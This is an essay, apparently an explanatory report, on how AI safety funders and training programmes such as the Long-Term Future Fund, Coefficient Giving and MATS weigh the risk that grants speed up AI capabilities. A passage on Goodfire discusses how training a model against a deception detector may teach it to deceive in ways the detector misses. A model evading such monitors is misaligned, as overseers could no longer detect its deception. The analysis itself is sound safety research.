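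A critic who commented on the same post considered the field harmful overall. The critic argued that capabilities research is easier and employs more people, so a finding that could help either side will probably help capabilities first. The critic recommended studying narrower questions that are useful mainly for safety, such as how a model represents values. Someone replied that if capabilities are easy to improve, researchers already have many ways to improve them, and one more may add little. The reply added that one workable idea could matter much more to safety research, which has hardly any.

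The critic's best example of the safe, focused research that others should do was activation addition, the steering technique that the Long-Term Future Fund had supported despite Linch Zhang's worries about spillover. Both the critic and Zhang worried about capabilities, and their disagreement makes sense if the critic was asking what the technique teaches people about models in general, while Zhang was asking who would pay for it.

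In a September 2023 survey, Habryka said he still guessed that general interpretability research did more good than harm, but that he felt very uncertain. He had been recommending grants for such research that year.

### What changed by 2026

By mid-2025, Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had moved away from hoping that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models. If Hobbhahn and Chan were right that safety benefits and spillover grow together, lower hopes for interpretability should also have reduced the worry about its spillover.

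Investors seem to value a partial understanding highly, though. Goodfire, a company founded to develop and apply interpretability, raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with two Goodfire leaders. Interpretability now has enough commercial backing that a $40,000 grant is unlikely to determine whether companies discover its uses. But a company with that much money can quickly turn a grantee's published finding into a product.

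In February 2026, Goodfire described a plan, which it calls intentional design, to use interpretability to shape what a model learns during training. It compared current training to a very expensive lottery ticket, because developers only find out afterwards what they have made. Goodfire presents intentional design as a way to give AI systems human values, but a developer who could choose what a model learns could also make it better at programming.

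Much of the criticism was that training on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it, which is a separate concern from spillover. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a forum debate from the same month, sets out this objection. If developers train a model until a deception detector stops reacting, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way the detector misses. Goodfire says it knows about the risk and is managing it. One participant defended the general idea of training on interpretability for some kinds of AI, and compared it to the way human compassion might depend on the brain reading its own internal signals.

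Hobbhahn and Chan had already warned in 2023 that developers might train against published tests for deception, but they considered this risk much less important than spillover. Three years later, the argument was mainly about this risk.

The participants in another discussion disagreed about how central the plan was to Goodfire. One saw it as a promising research direction and said all the work for real customers he knew of was about other things. A critic had heard from people who had worked with the company that the plan was crucial to sales. Goodfire's chief scientist confirmed the first account. A small funder would have the same difficulty with an applicant whose research might become a business, because the use that worries the funder may still be only an idea.

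### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI measures trends in AI, such as how much computing power developers use, and builds tests of what models can do. Most of its money has come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *Funders* page lists about $13.3 million from the foundation between June 2022 and March 2025. It has also had smaller funders, including the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave $200,000 through Manifund in January 2025 for a new benchmark.

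In April 2025, Epoch's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that planned to build simulated workplaces where AI agents could practise whole jobs. Its eventual aim was to automate all work. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that the head of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic took the announcement as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into capabilities work.

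The evidence for that second charge is weak. Measuring what AI agents can't yet do is good preparation for starting a company that trains them to do it, and the founders took their expertise with them. But one of the people who accused them of betraying their funders admitted not knowing which of Epoch's results, if any, Mechanize was using. Habryka wondered whether the company would have had to pay Epoch for its benchmarks. The clearest spillover was the founders' move from Epoch to Mechanize, which no review of Epoch's research plans would have caught.

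Reviewers might have noticed the founders' opinions. Several people on the Effective Altruism Forum said all three had been openly sceptical of the usual arguments about AI risk for some time, and that Epoch had never been a safety organisation. (One defender of Mechanize disclosed that he had invested in it.) Others replied that Epoch had raised money and recruited staff on the forum, so donors could reasonably have assumed it shared their concerns.

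Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, changed his mind about AI risk, though not about any grant. He said he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence on the subject, had grown more sceptical of the danger as he learned more, and now supported faster AI development overall. He added that his staff held a range of views and that people much more worried than he was still relied on Epoch's data.

An organisation that studies whether AI is dangerous can't promise to conclude that it is. If a funder withdraws support whenever the organisation's staff become less worried, its findings will be less useful to everyone. But a donor who pays for several years of research in order to reduce AI risk may have a fair complaint if the organisation's purpose changes halfway through. In February 2023, Epoch was raising money to cover its work until September 2025. One commenter suggested that an organisation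 in this position might be obliged to return unspent money or pass it to another project. Shorter grants would reduce the problem, but would make staff less secure and more dependent on pleasing the funder.

Coefficient Giving gave Epoch another $8.5 million in the month of the announcement, then about $26.1 million in 2026, including $22.7 million in October. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $646,000 in two grants that year. Both funders almost certainly knew of the risk. Epoch AI says it is "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good, and that many of its projects may help to advance AI, including the mathematics benchmark it built with OpenAI. The later grants suggest that both funders still thought the public information was worth the risk, but the grants don't show what either funder thought of Mechanize.

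### Benchmarks that might speed up what they measure

Open Philanthropy faced a similar question in 2023, when Ajeya Cotra, a senior programme officer there, wanted to invite proposals for benchmarks that would measure how well AI agents handle real work. She expected the benchmarks to speed up progress towards superhuman AI, for example by revealing commercial uses, but thought the benefits of better information would outweigh this.

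Cotra was worried about the unilateralist's curse, so she asked 47 experienced people in AI safety whether the plan would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Eleven said they felt torn at first. Few funders have done this much to test a judgment about spillover before acting on it.

A critic of the survey pointed out that Cotra had chosen the respondents herself and that their answers weren't anonymous. She had a lot of influence over funding in their field, so some may have been reluctant to object. The 17 people who didn't reply could also have narrowed the majority, but even if all of them had been opposed, 25 would have been in favour and 18 against.

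Habryka leaned positive, but said a lot depended on how much the programme would spend on building advanced agents. He thought a $5 million training run would be bad, but experiments costing less than about $1 million were probably fine. Soares had no idea whether the programme would help, partly because he feared that the tests would give people a false sense of security.

The call for proposals excluded projects to build more capable agents, but the foundation had told applicants that some of this work was unavoidable. Researchers need a good enough agent to find out what a model can do. AI Safety Camp's project on agency overhang, which had far less money, faced the same difficulty.

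In 2024, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum questioned two of the resulting grants, both to groups whose leaders had good reasons of their own to want better agents. One was $1,045,620 to a Princeton group for a software engineering benchmark. The group's leader described his goal as building intelligent agents. The other was $547,452 to a Carnegie Mellon group for a benchmark of office and programming tasks. That group's leader had co-founded a company that was developing an open-source programming agent.

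Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the people who replied, thought it could still make sense to fund the useful part of someone's work, especially a benchmark, since a funder can easily see whether the researchers have produced one. He expected that without it, developers looking for a target would use some other benchmark, while people trying to understand AI might have nothing as good. His main doubt was whether the results would be worth the price. Another participant asked whether the foundation's money was directly paying for the open-source agent, and got no public answer there.

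Coefficient Giving later reported that companies or evaluators had used several benchmarks from the programme to test frontier models before release. That supports Cotra's prediction of benefits, but nobody seems to have measured the acceleration she also predicted. The foundation's next call asked for benchmarks of capabilities relevant to global catastrophes. One respondent to the 2023 survey had been more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities than about tests of ordinary work. The foundation may have come to agree with that respondent, or it may have become more interested in catastrophic risks.

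### Published reversals by funders

None of these funders seems to have publicly said that it overestimated or underestimated a grant's spillover. The foundation behind the benchmark programme defended its decision in advance and later reported a success. Zhang guessed that the Long-Term Future Fund had been right about activation addition. People who publicly changed their minds mostly did so about how dangerous AI is, how fast a method would work, or how much money a product attracted.

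Small funders sometimes revise other judgments in public. In 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $200,000 to the founders of the prediction market Manifold, and Zhang, who had evaluated the application, soon felt very good about the grant. In a June 2023 addendum, published by Bergal and colleagues, he was more confused about its value. The team had performed well, but investors had become less generous towards start-ups and the fund had less money, so $200,000 was a bigger sacrifice than it had seemed. He was also unsure, in hindsight, how happy to be about a $71,000 grant for advice on regulating prediction markets.

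Habryka revised a judgment in the other direction after Alexander Turner's research produced more insight than he expected. He wrote that he had been at least partly wrong to consider that line of research unpromising. He treated this as a reason to give Turner more money, because he thought a researcher who can prove a funder wrong is worth supporting. Bergal and colleagues also calculated that the fund would have rejected 28% of its earlier 2022 grants under the higher threshold it adopted at the end of that year. The fund raised the threshold because it was short of money, not because it had found new problems with those projects.

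A fund manager can check whether a team is still working and how much money the fund has left. Finding out whether an AI company used a grantee's method is much harder, and the company may never disclose it. Publicly revising a judgment about spillover would also draw attention to the method, and could embarrass a grantee who did what the fund had agreed to pay for.

Saying little about spillover can also put off donors. The prospective donor who challenged the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 said they were ready to send $300,000 to $400,000 that day, but worried that AI safety funding was really advancing capabilities. One manager replied that the fund's money probably kept some researchers out of AI companies, based on conversations with people considering jobs there. Neither this manager nor the colleague who admitted that the fund kept poor records cited a past grant whose spillover the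 fund had predicted correctly.

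## Is screening for spillover worth its costs?

The prospective donor of 2023 kept the $300,000 to $400,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund probably lost about three times that amount. Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh (2023) explained in the fundraising post that started the exchange that Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to a limit the fund hadn't yet reached. The lost money would have paid for 21 to 28 average-sized grants.

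The donor suspected that AI safety was really a front for capabilities research, in which case the world was better off without those grants. The donor told the fund's managers that it probably wasn't worth their time to argue, but thought other donors might like some reassurance. Three managers replied, but none offered much reassurance.

### Three managers reply

Zhang wrote that he couldn't convince anyone that a donation would definitely do more good than harm, because that wouldn't be true. He doubted that any attempt to improve the long-term future could have more than a 60% or 70% chance of turning out well. These figures were guesses that he asked readers not to rely on, and he thought anything from slightly above 50% to about 90% was defensible.

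A fund can partly make up for this uncertainty by making many grants. Zhang compared them to tosses of a coin that slightly favours heads. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants, and each has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. The fund does a net 20 units of good on average. If the grants succeed or fail independently, it does net harm only about 2% of the time.

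Zhang gave two main reasons why real grants are riskier than this. First, their errors may be correlated. If all 100 grants depend on the same mistaken idea about AI, they fail together, and the chance of a negative total rises from 2% to 40%. Second, a single grant may dominate the total. One project that did 50 units of harm would do more than twice as much harm as the other 99 would, on average, do good. His gut feeling was that the correlation was high but well short of complete, and that a few grants were reasonably likely to outweigh the rest.

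Correlated errors are a particular problem for screening, because managers who share a mistake will approve the same harmful projects however carefully they read each application. Zhang's colleagues may be an example. He thought they were more optimistic than most users of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, about making AI systems safe with methods close to current ones. He also expected such research to cause more spillover than other approaches.

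Lawrence Chan, who worked at the model-testing group ARC Evals, had recently evaluated more of the fund's AI safety applications than anyone else. He sympathised with the concerns of "Linch and Oli" but was more reassuring about research grants. He argued that, apart from some early RLHF work, people in AI safety who advanced capabilities had done so on purpose, and that GPT-3, for example, was not a side effect of safety research.

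That claim is about history, so others can check it, although Chan didn't offer a systematic count. Zhang's own examples support it. He mentioned that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded DeepMind partly out of concern about safety, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, introduced them to their first funder. A fund manager looking for risky methods in research proposals would have missed both events.

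Chan also guessed that research aimed at a particular goal is about ten times as effective as research that advances it by accident. He wasn't sure of the exact figure, and he applied it only to non-foundational research. By his estimate, a $40,000 safety project does about as much for capabilities as $4,000 spent on capabilities research.

The estimate also implies a surprisingly large spillover from capabilities work to safety. Suppose 1,000 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities. The safety researchers would accidentally do the work of 100 capabilities researchers, speeding up capabilities by about 1%. The capabilities researchers would accidentally do the work of 1,000 safety researchers, as much as the whole safety field does on purpose. Many people in AI safety would find that hard to believe. The true rate of spillover probably varies enormously between projects, so a fund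 manager can't safely apply the average to a single proposal. The average may not apply at all to basic interpretability research, which is arguably foundational.

Chan, one of the fund's managers, also thought its grants kept some researchers out of AI companies. He knew of people interviewing for capabilities teams at Anthropic because they wanted a secure job somewhere near AI safety and had found few other options. It is unclear how many of them would have chosen differently with a grant.

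Zhang agreed while money was short, because the fund was then mostly supporting people who already had good alternatives. With more money, it would also support people who were still learning. He expected those grants to be more likely to cause spillover, but still thought they were good value.

Oliver Habryka found the donor's worry "pretty plausible". He doubted that AI safety was literally a front, and thought it more likely that AI companies and people building their own influence had captured much of the field. He could offer little reassurance except that he thought about the problem a lot and tried to counteract it in his own evaluations, which by then were a small minority of the fund's total. His reply gave his judgment about incentives but no evidence about particular grants.

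Another participant listed ways a safety grant could backfire even if it produced no methods useful to AI companies. It might draw other researchers into a dead end, or make AI just safe enough that companies take bigger risks. It might also prevent a small accident that would have persuaded governments to act. The participant still favoured funding promising research, because capabilities would almost certainly outpace alignment if nobody worked on it. A fund that screens only for spillover would miss most of these harms.

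### When the spillover is a person

Fellows' careers may be the largest source of spillover from fellowships, because a trained researcher can keep inventing methods for decades, whereas a company can learn one method from a paper.

In May 2023, MATS answered critics who thought training programmes were expanding AI safety too quickly, a concern known as "mass movement building". The critics feared, among other things, that the programmes added to excitement about AI and trained people who would end up working on capabilities.

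MATS replied that most of its fellows would have worked in machine learning anyway. The median fellow was a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject, and only 10% were undergraduates. The programme also tried to deter people who mainly wanted a career in AI by advertising mostly within AI safety communities, requiring some knowledge of the field, and paying much less than the median fellow could earn as an industry intern.

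MATS also guessed that adding one fellow to safety work would offset adding five to ten typical researchers to capabilities work. It thought most capabilities researchers did pointless work, such as image generation, and that safety had more easy problems left to solve. By that estimate, the programme would do more harm than good only if at least 83% of its alumni joined capabilities teams.

The comparison is too generous, because MATS alumni aren't typical researchers. The programme selects very capable people and introduces them to leading scientists, so an alumnus who helps train a frontier model could do far more for capabilities than someone working on image generation. If each such alumnus counts as ten typical capabilities researchers, the programme breaks even when between a third and a half of its alumni join capabilities teams. That share is still much higher than any published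 figure.

The published figures are hard to compare. In MATS's 2024 survey of early alumni, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) said they worked on capabilities. A correction later described three people in that category, two of whom had replied too late for the statistics. One worked on alignment and pretraining at Anthropic, another was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and the third was at an incubator, working on start-ups meant to improve safety. Pretraining is the stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. More than half of the alumni hadn't answered the survey, and those who had left AI safety may have been less likely to respond.

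A more recent figure is much higher. In comments on Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), someone apparently from MATS wrote that eight alumni had safety jobs for every one with a capabilities job. According to MATS's 2026 home page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, 80% of more than 527 alumni work in alignment, transparency and security. If the ratio applies to the same group, roughly 420 alumni work on safety and 50 on capabilities. The commenter now thought that one new safety researcher might make up for about 100 capabilities researchers, though they didn't think ten was a crazy estimate either.

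MATS also has data from a 2025 survey, but the published analysis is confusing. The table implies that 81% of 106 respondents worked at a frontier AI company and 95% at an AI safety organisation, so at least three-quarters must have worked at both. The written summary gives a lower range for safety organisations, and neither separates safety jobs at AI companies from capabilities jobs. In September 2026, MATS advertised for someone to measure its results, and admitted in *Impact Analyst* (2026) that its view of its own impact was "still more qualitative than it should be".

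Mentors may be able to spot some of the risk early. In MATS's winter 2023-24 cohort, they rated how committed each fellow was to reducing risks from AI. A score of five out of ten described someone who might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient, and 15% of fellows scored five or less. A critic objected that many mentors worked at leading AI companies, the same career choice he worried fellows would make. MATS answered that those mentors had given lower scores than the others, on average. They may have been stricter, or less committed fellows may have chosen to work with them. MATS hasn't published a comparison of the scores with fellows' later jobs, which would show whether the scores predict where fellows go to work.

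Job titles may also be a poor measure of spillover. Another commenter on Bergal's post argued that safety researchers can speed up capabilities while still working on safety, by using methods that make today's models reliable enough to sell but will fail on more powerful ones. On this view, many of MATS's 420 safety researchers would count as part of the spillover.

A supporter of MATS defended the programme with hypothetical numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, which is a large improvement if safety mainly needs to keep pace with capabilities. But the number of capabilities researchers also rises by 5%, so dangerous systems might arrive sooner.

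The most sweeping criticism was that earlier efforts to recruit people into AI safety had led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, recruitment may have done more harm than good. Bergal, who now works at Coefficient Giving, replied that anyone who blames recruitment for these companies should also credit it with the movement that warned about AI. She thought that without the movement, the world would be facing the same risks with less understanding and not much more time. Habryka thought recruitment had plausibly been harmful overall, but not obviously so. He suggested asking whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or places that reward helping others understand what is happening.

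Bergal's main evidence is that programmes change careers. In a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60% named a programme or organisation funded by her team among the four biggest influences on their career. Her team chose people already in the field or close to it, so the survey can't measure how many others the same programmes sent into capabilities. If programmes have this much influence, organisers who take credit for alumni in safety can't assume that the rest would have joined capabilities teams anyway. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the programme, and was less than 70% sure that this was a good thing.

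### An invented screening model

Some simple arithmetic shows what the decision to refuse a project depends on. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a fund receives 100 proposals, of which 10 would do more harm than good because of spillover. Reviewers flag 70% of the harmful proposals and 20% of the others:

- Harmful proposals flagged: 10 × 0.7 = 7
- Good proposals flagged: 90 × 0.2 = 18

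The reviewers flag 25 proposals, of which only 7 are harmful. If the fund refuses all 25 and nobody else funds them, the world loses 18 good projects and avoids 7 harmful ones. Refusing them all is worthwhile only if a harmful project does more than 18 ÷ 7, or about 2.6, times as much harm as a good project does good.

The answer changes quickly with the base rate, which is the share of all proposals that are harmful.

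| Harmful proposals per 100 | Flagged and harmful | Flagged but good | Refusal pays if a harmful project costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 19.8 | 28 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 19 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 7 | 18 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 14 | 16 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 21 | 14 | 0.7 |

The managers who replied to the donor would probably choose different rows. If RLHF is the only serious case, as Chan believed, the base rate may be 1% or less. In that case, a fund should refuse flagged projects only if the harmful ones are disastrous. Habryka thought RLHF was about that harmful, so he could accept Chan's base rate and still want strict screening. Zhang's guess implies that at least 30% of projects turn out badly, but he was counting every kind of harm, including many that no reviewer could foresee.

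The result also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they catch only 30% of harmful projects and still flag 20% of the good ones, then at the original base rate a harmful project has to do more than 6 times as much harm as a good project does good before refusing flagged proposals is worthwhile. If they flag proposals at random, that threshold rises to 9 times. Studies of reviewers in other fields give little reason to assume that they would catch 70% of harmful projects.

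A fund could have a second, equally accurate reviewer independently read the 25 flagged proposals, and refuse only those that both reviewers flag. It would then refuse about 5 harmful projects and 3.6 good ones. This is better than funding everything if a harmful project does more than about 0.7 times as much harm as a good project does good. It is also better than refusing every flagged project, unless that ratio is above about 7, in which case the harm from the two extra harmful projects funded outweighs the benefit of the extra good ones.

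A second opinion costs little compared with the projects it saves. In 2023, the fund paid managers $60 an hour unless they volunteered their time. At four hours per proposal, 25 second opinions would cost $6,000, or about a seventh of an average grant. The benefit would be much smaller if both reviewers shared the same assumptions about AI, because they would tend to make the same errors, a problem that worried Zhang.

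The fund could also ask for changes, such as keeping some code private. If the changes reduce each good project's value by a tenth and halve the harm from each harmful one, the fund gives up 1.8 units of good and avoids half the harm from seven projects. That is worthwhile if a harmful project would otherwise do more than about 0.5 units of harm. But the grantees have to do what they agreed to. Zhang and Parikh admitted that a fund has much less control over its grantees than the head of a medium-sized organisation has over its staff, and they didn't expect this to change.

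Refusing projects also loses less value than the table shows when a fund is short of money, because the fund can give the same money to someone else. If the next 25 projects on the list are worth 0.8 each on average, after allowing for any harm they might do, replacing the flagged projects with them would gain 20 units and lose at most 18. The replacement would be worthwhile even if the harmful projects did no damage. The Long-Term Future Fund was roughly in this position in 2023. A fund with more money than good applications has no other good project to fund, so it loses the full value of each good project it refuses.

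### How recent AI progress changes the case

Some changes since 2023 make spillover from small grants less important. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, points out in *AI safety undervalues founders* that frontier AI companies doubled or tripled in size each year while safety organisations worried about growing too fast. Three years at that pace makes a company 8 to 27 times larger, so a grantee's accidental contribution is a much smaller share of the total. Bergal expects future recruitment to speed up AI much less than it may have in the past, because so many other people and so much money are now involved.

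AI systems also now write most of the leading companies' code and do a growing share of their research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) described the automation of AI research as a real possibility. A training method that companies might have taken a year to find in 2023 may now take their own systems only weeks, so publishing it would make less difference.

Automation may reduce spillover through careers too. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that about half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Such people couldn't do much to advance capabilities if they joined an AI company. They would also do less for safety research, so the lower risk of spillover isn't a strong argument for funding their training. Another commenter replied that most of the good people do in AI safety comes from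 work other than research, such as explaining the risks.

Growth in training budgets, however, makes each instance of spillover more serious. A method that cuts training costs by 1% saves $1 million for a company that spends $100 million on training, and $100 million for one that spends $10 billion. Either company can use the savings to train a larger model. The grantee's share of all AI research may be shrinking, but a general improvement applies across the company's work.

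Obscure papers are also less likely to go unnoticed than they once were. Companies used to need an engineer to notice a result, understand it and find time to try it, and most small projects probably never got that far. AI agents can read far more papers and test many of their ideas automatically. This would weaken one of the main natural limits on spillover, though nobody seems to have measured how often companies now pick up ideas this way. Grantees have the same tools, so $40,000 buys much more research than in 2023, which could include more harmful research.

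The safety field's own plans may matter most. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd described a common strategy of building AI systems that speed up alignment research more than capabilities research. The host worried that this was close to letting AI improve itself. A tool that helps an AI system design experiments, find mistakes in its code and interpret the results would be as useful for making a more capable model as for studying deception. If that model then does better research, even a small gain could lead to further gains.

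Kidd went further and said that "all safety work is capabilities work". He thought the only way to avoid spillover completely would be for a totally loyal team with enormous resources to work in secret until its system was ready. Otherwise, he argued, safer systems have to perform well enough for people to choose them over more dangerous ones. Fund managers who agree can't refuse a project for spillover alone, because that would rule out every useful project. They would have to estimate how much spillover to expect, which is harder than deciding whether there would be any. For AI research tools, they could start by asking whether the tool does anything for alignment researchers that it wouldn't do equally well for a capabilities team.

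Philanthropic money is growing as well. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave more than $150 million in 2025 to bring people into work on catastrophic risks. Kairos, which runs a remote mentorship programme and supports university groups, announced in September 2026 that it had raised $50 million, according to a list of posts on EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* page. A commenter on Bergal's post expected much more money from donors who had become rich at Anthropic, and thought good people and projects would then be scarcer than funding.

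This has mixed effects on the value of screening. Screening does less good when there is nothing equally good to fund in place of a good project it rejects, or when several other funders have money to spend and might support a harmful project it turns away. But new funders may feel pressure to spend quickly, and Zhang expected larger budgets to reach the less experienced people whose grants he thought most likely to cause spillover.

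But more money can also pay for better judgment. In the year before the 2023 exchange, EA Funds spent about $700,000 on running costs and gave away $35 million, so it spent 2 cents for every dollar granted. At that rate, a fund granting $10 million would have $200,000 for all its running costs, from legal work to evaluating applications. Another half a cent per dollar would add $50,000, enough for more than 200 second opinions that take four hours each.
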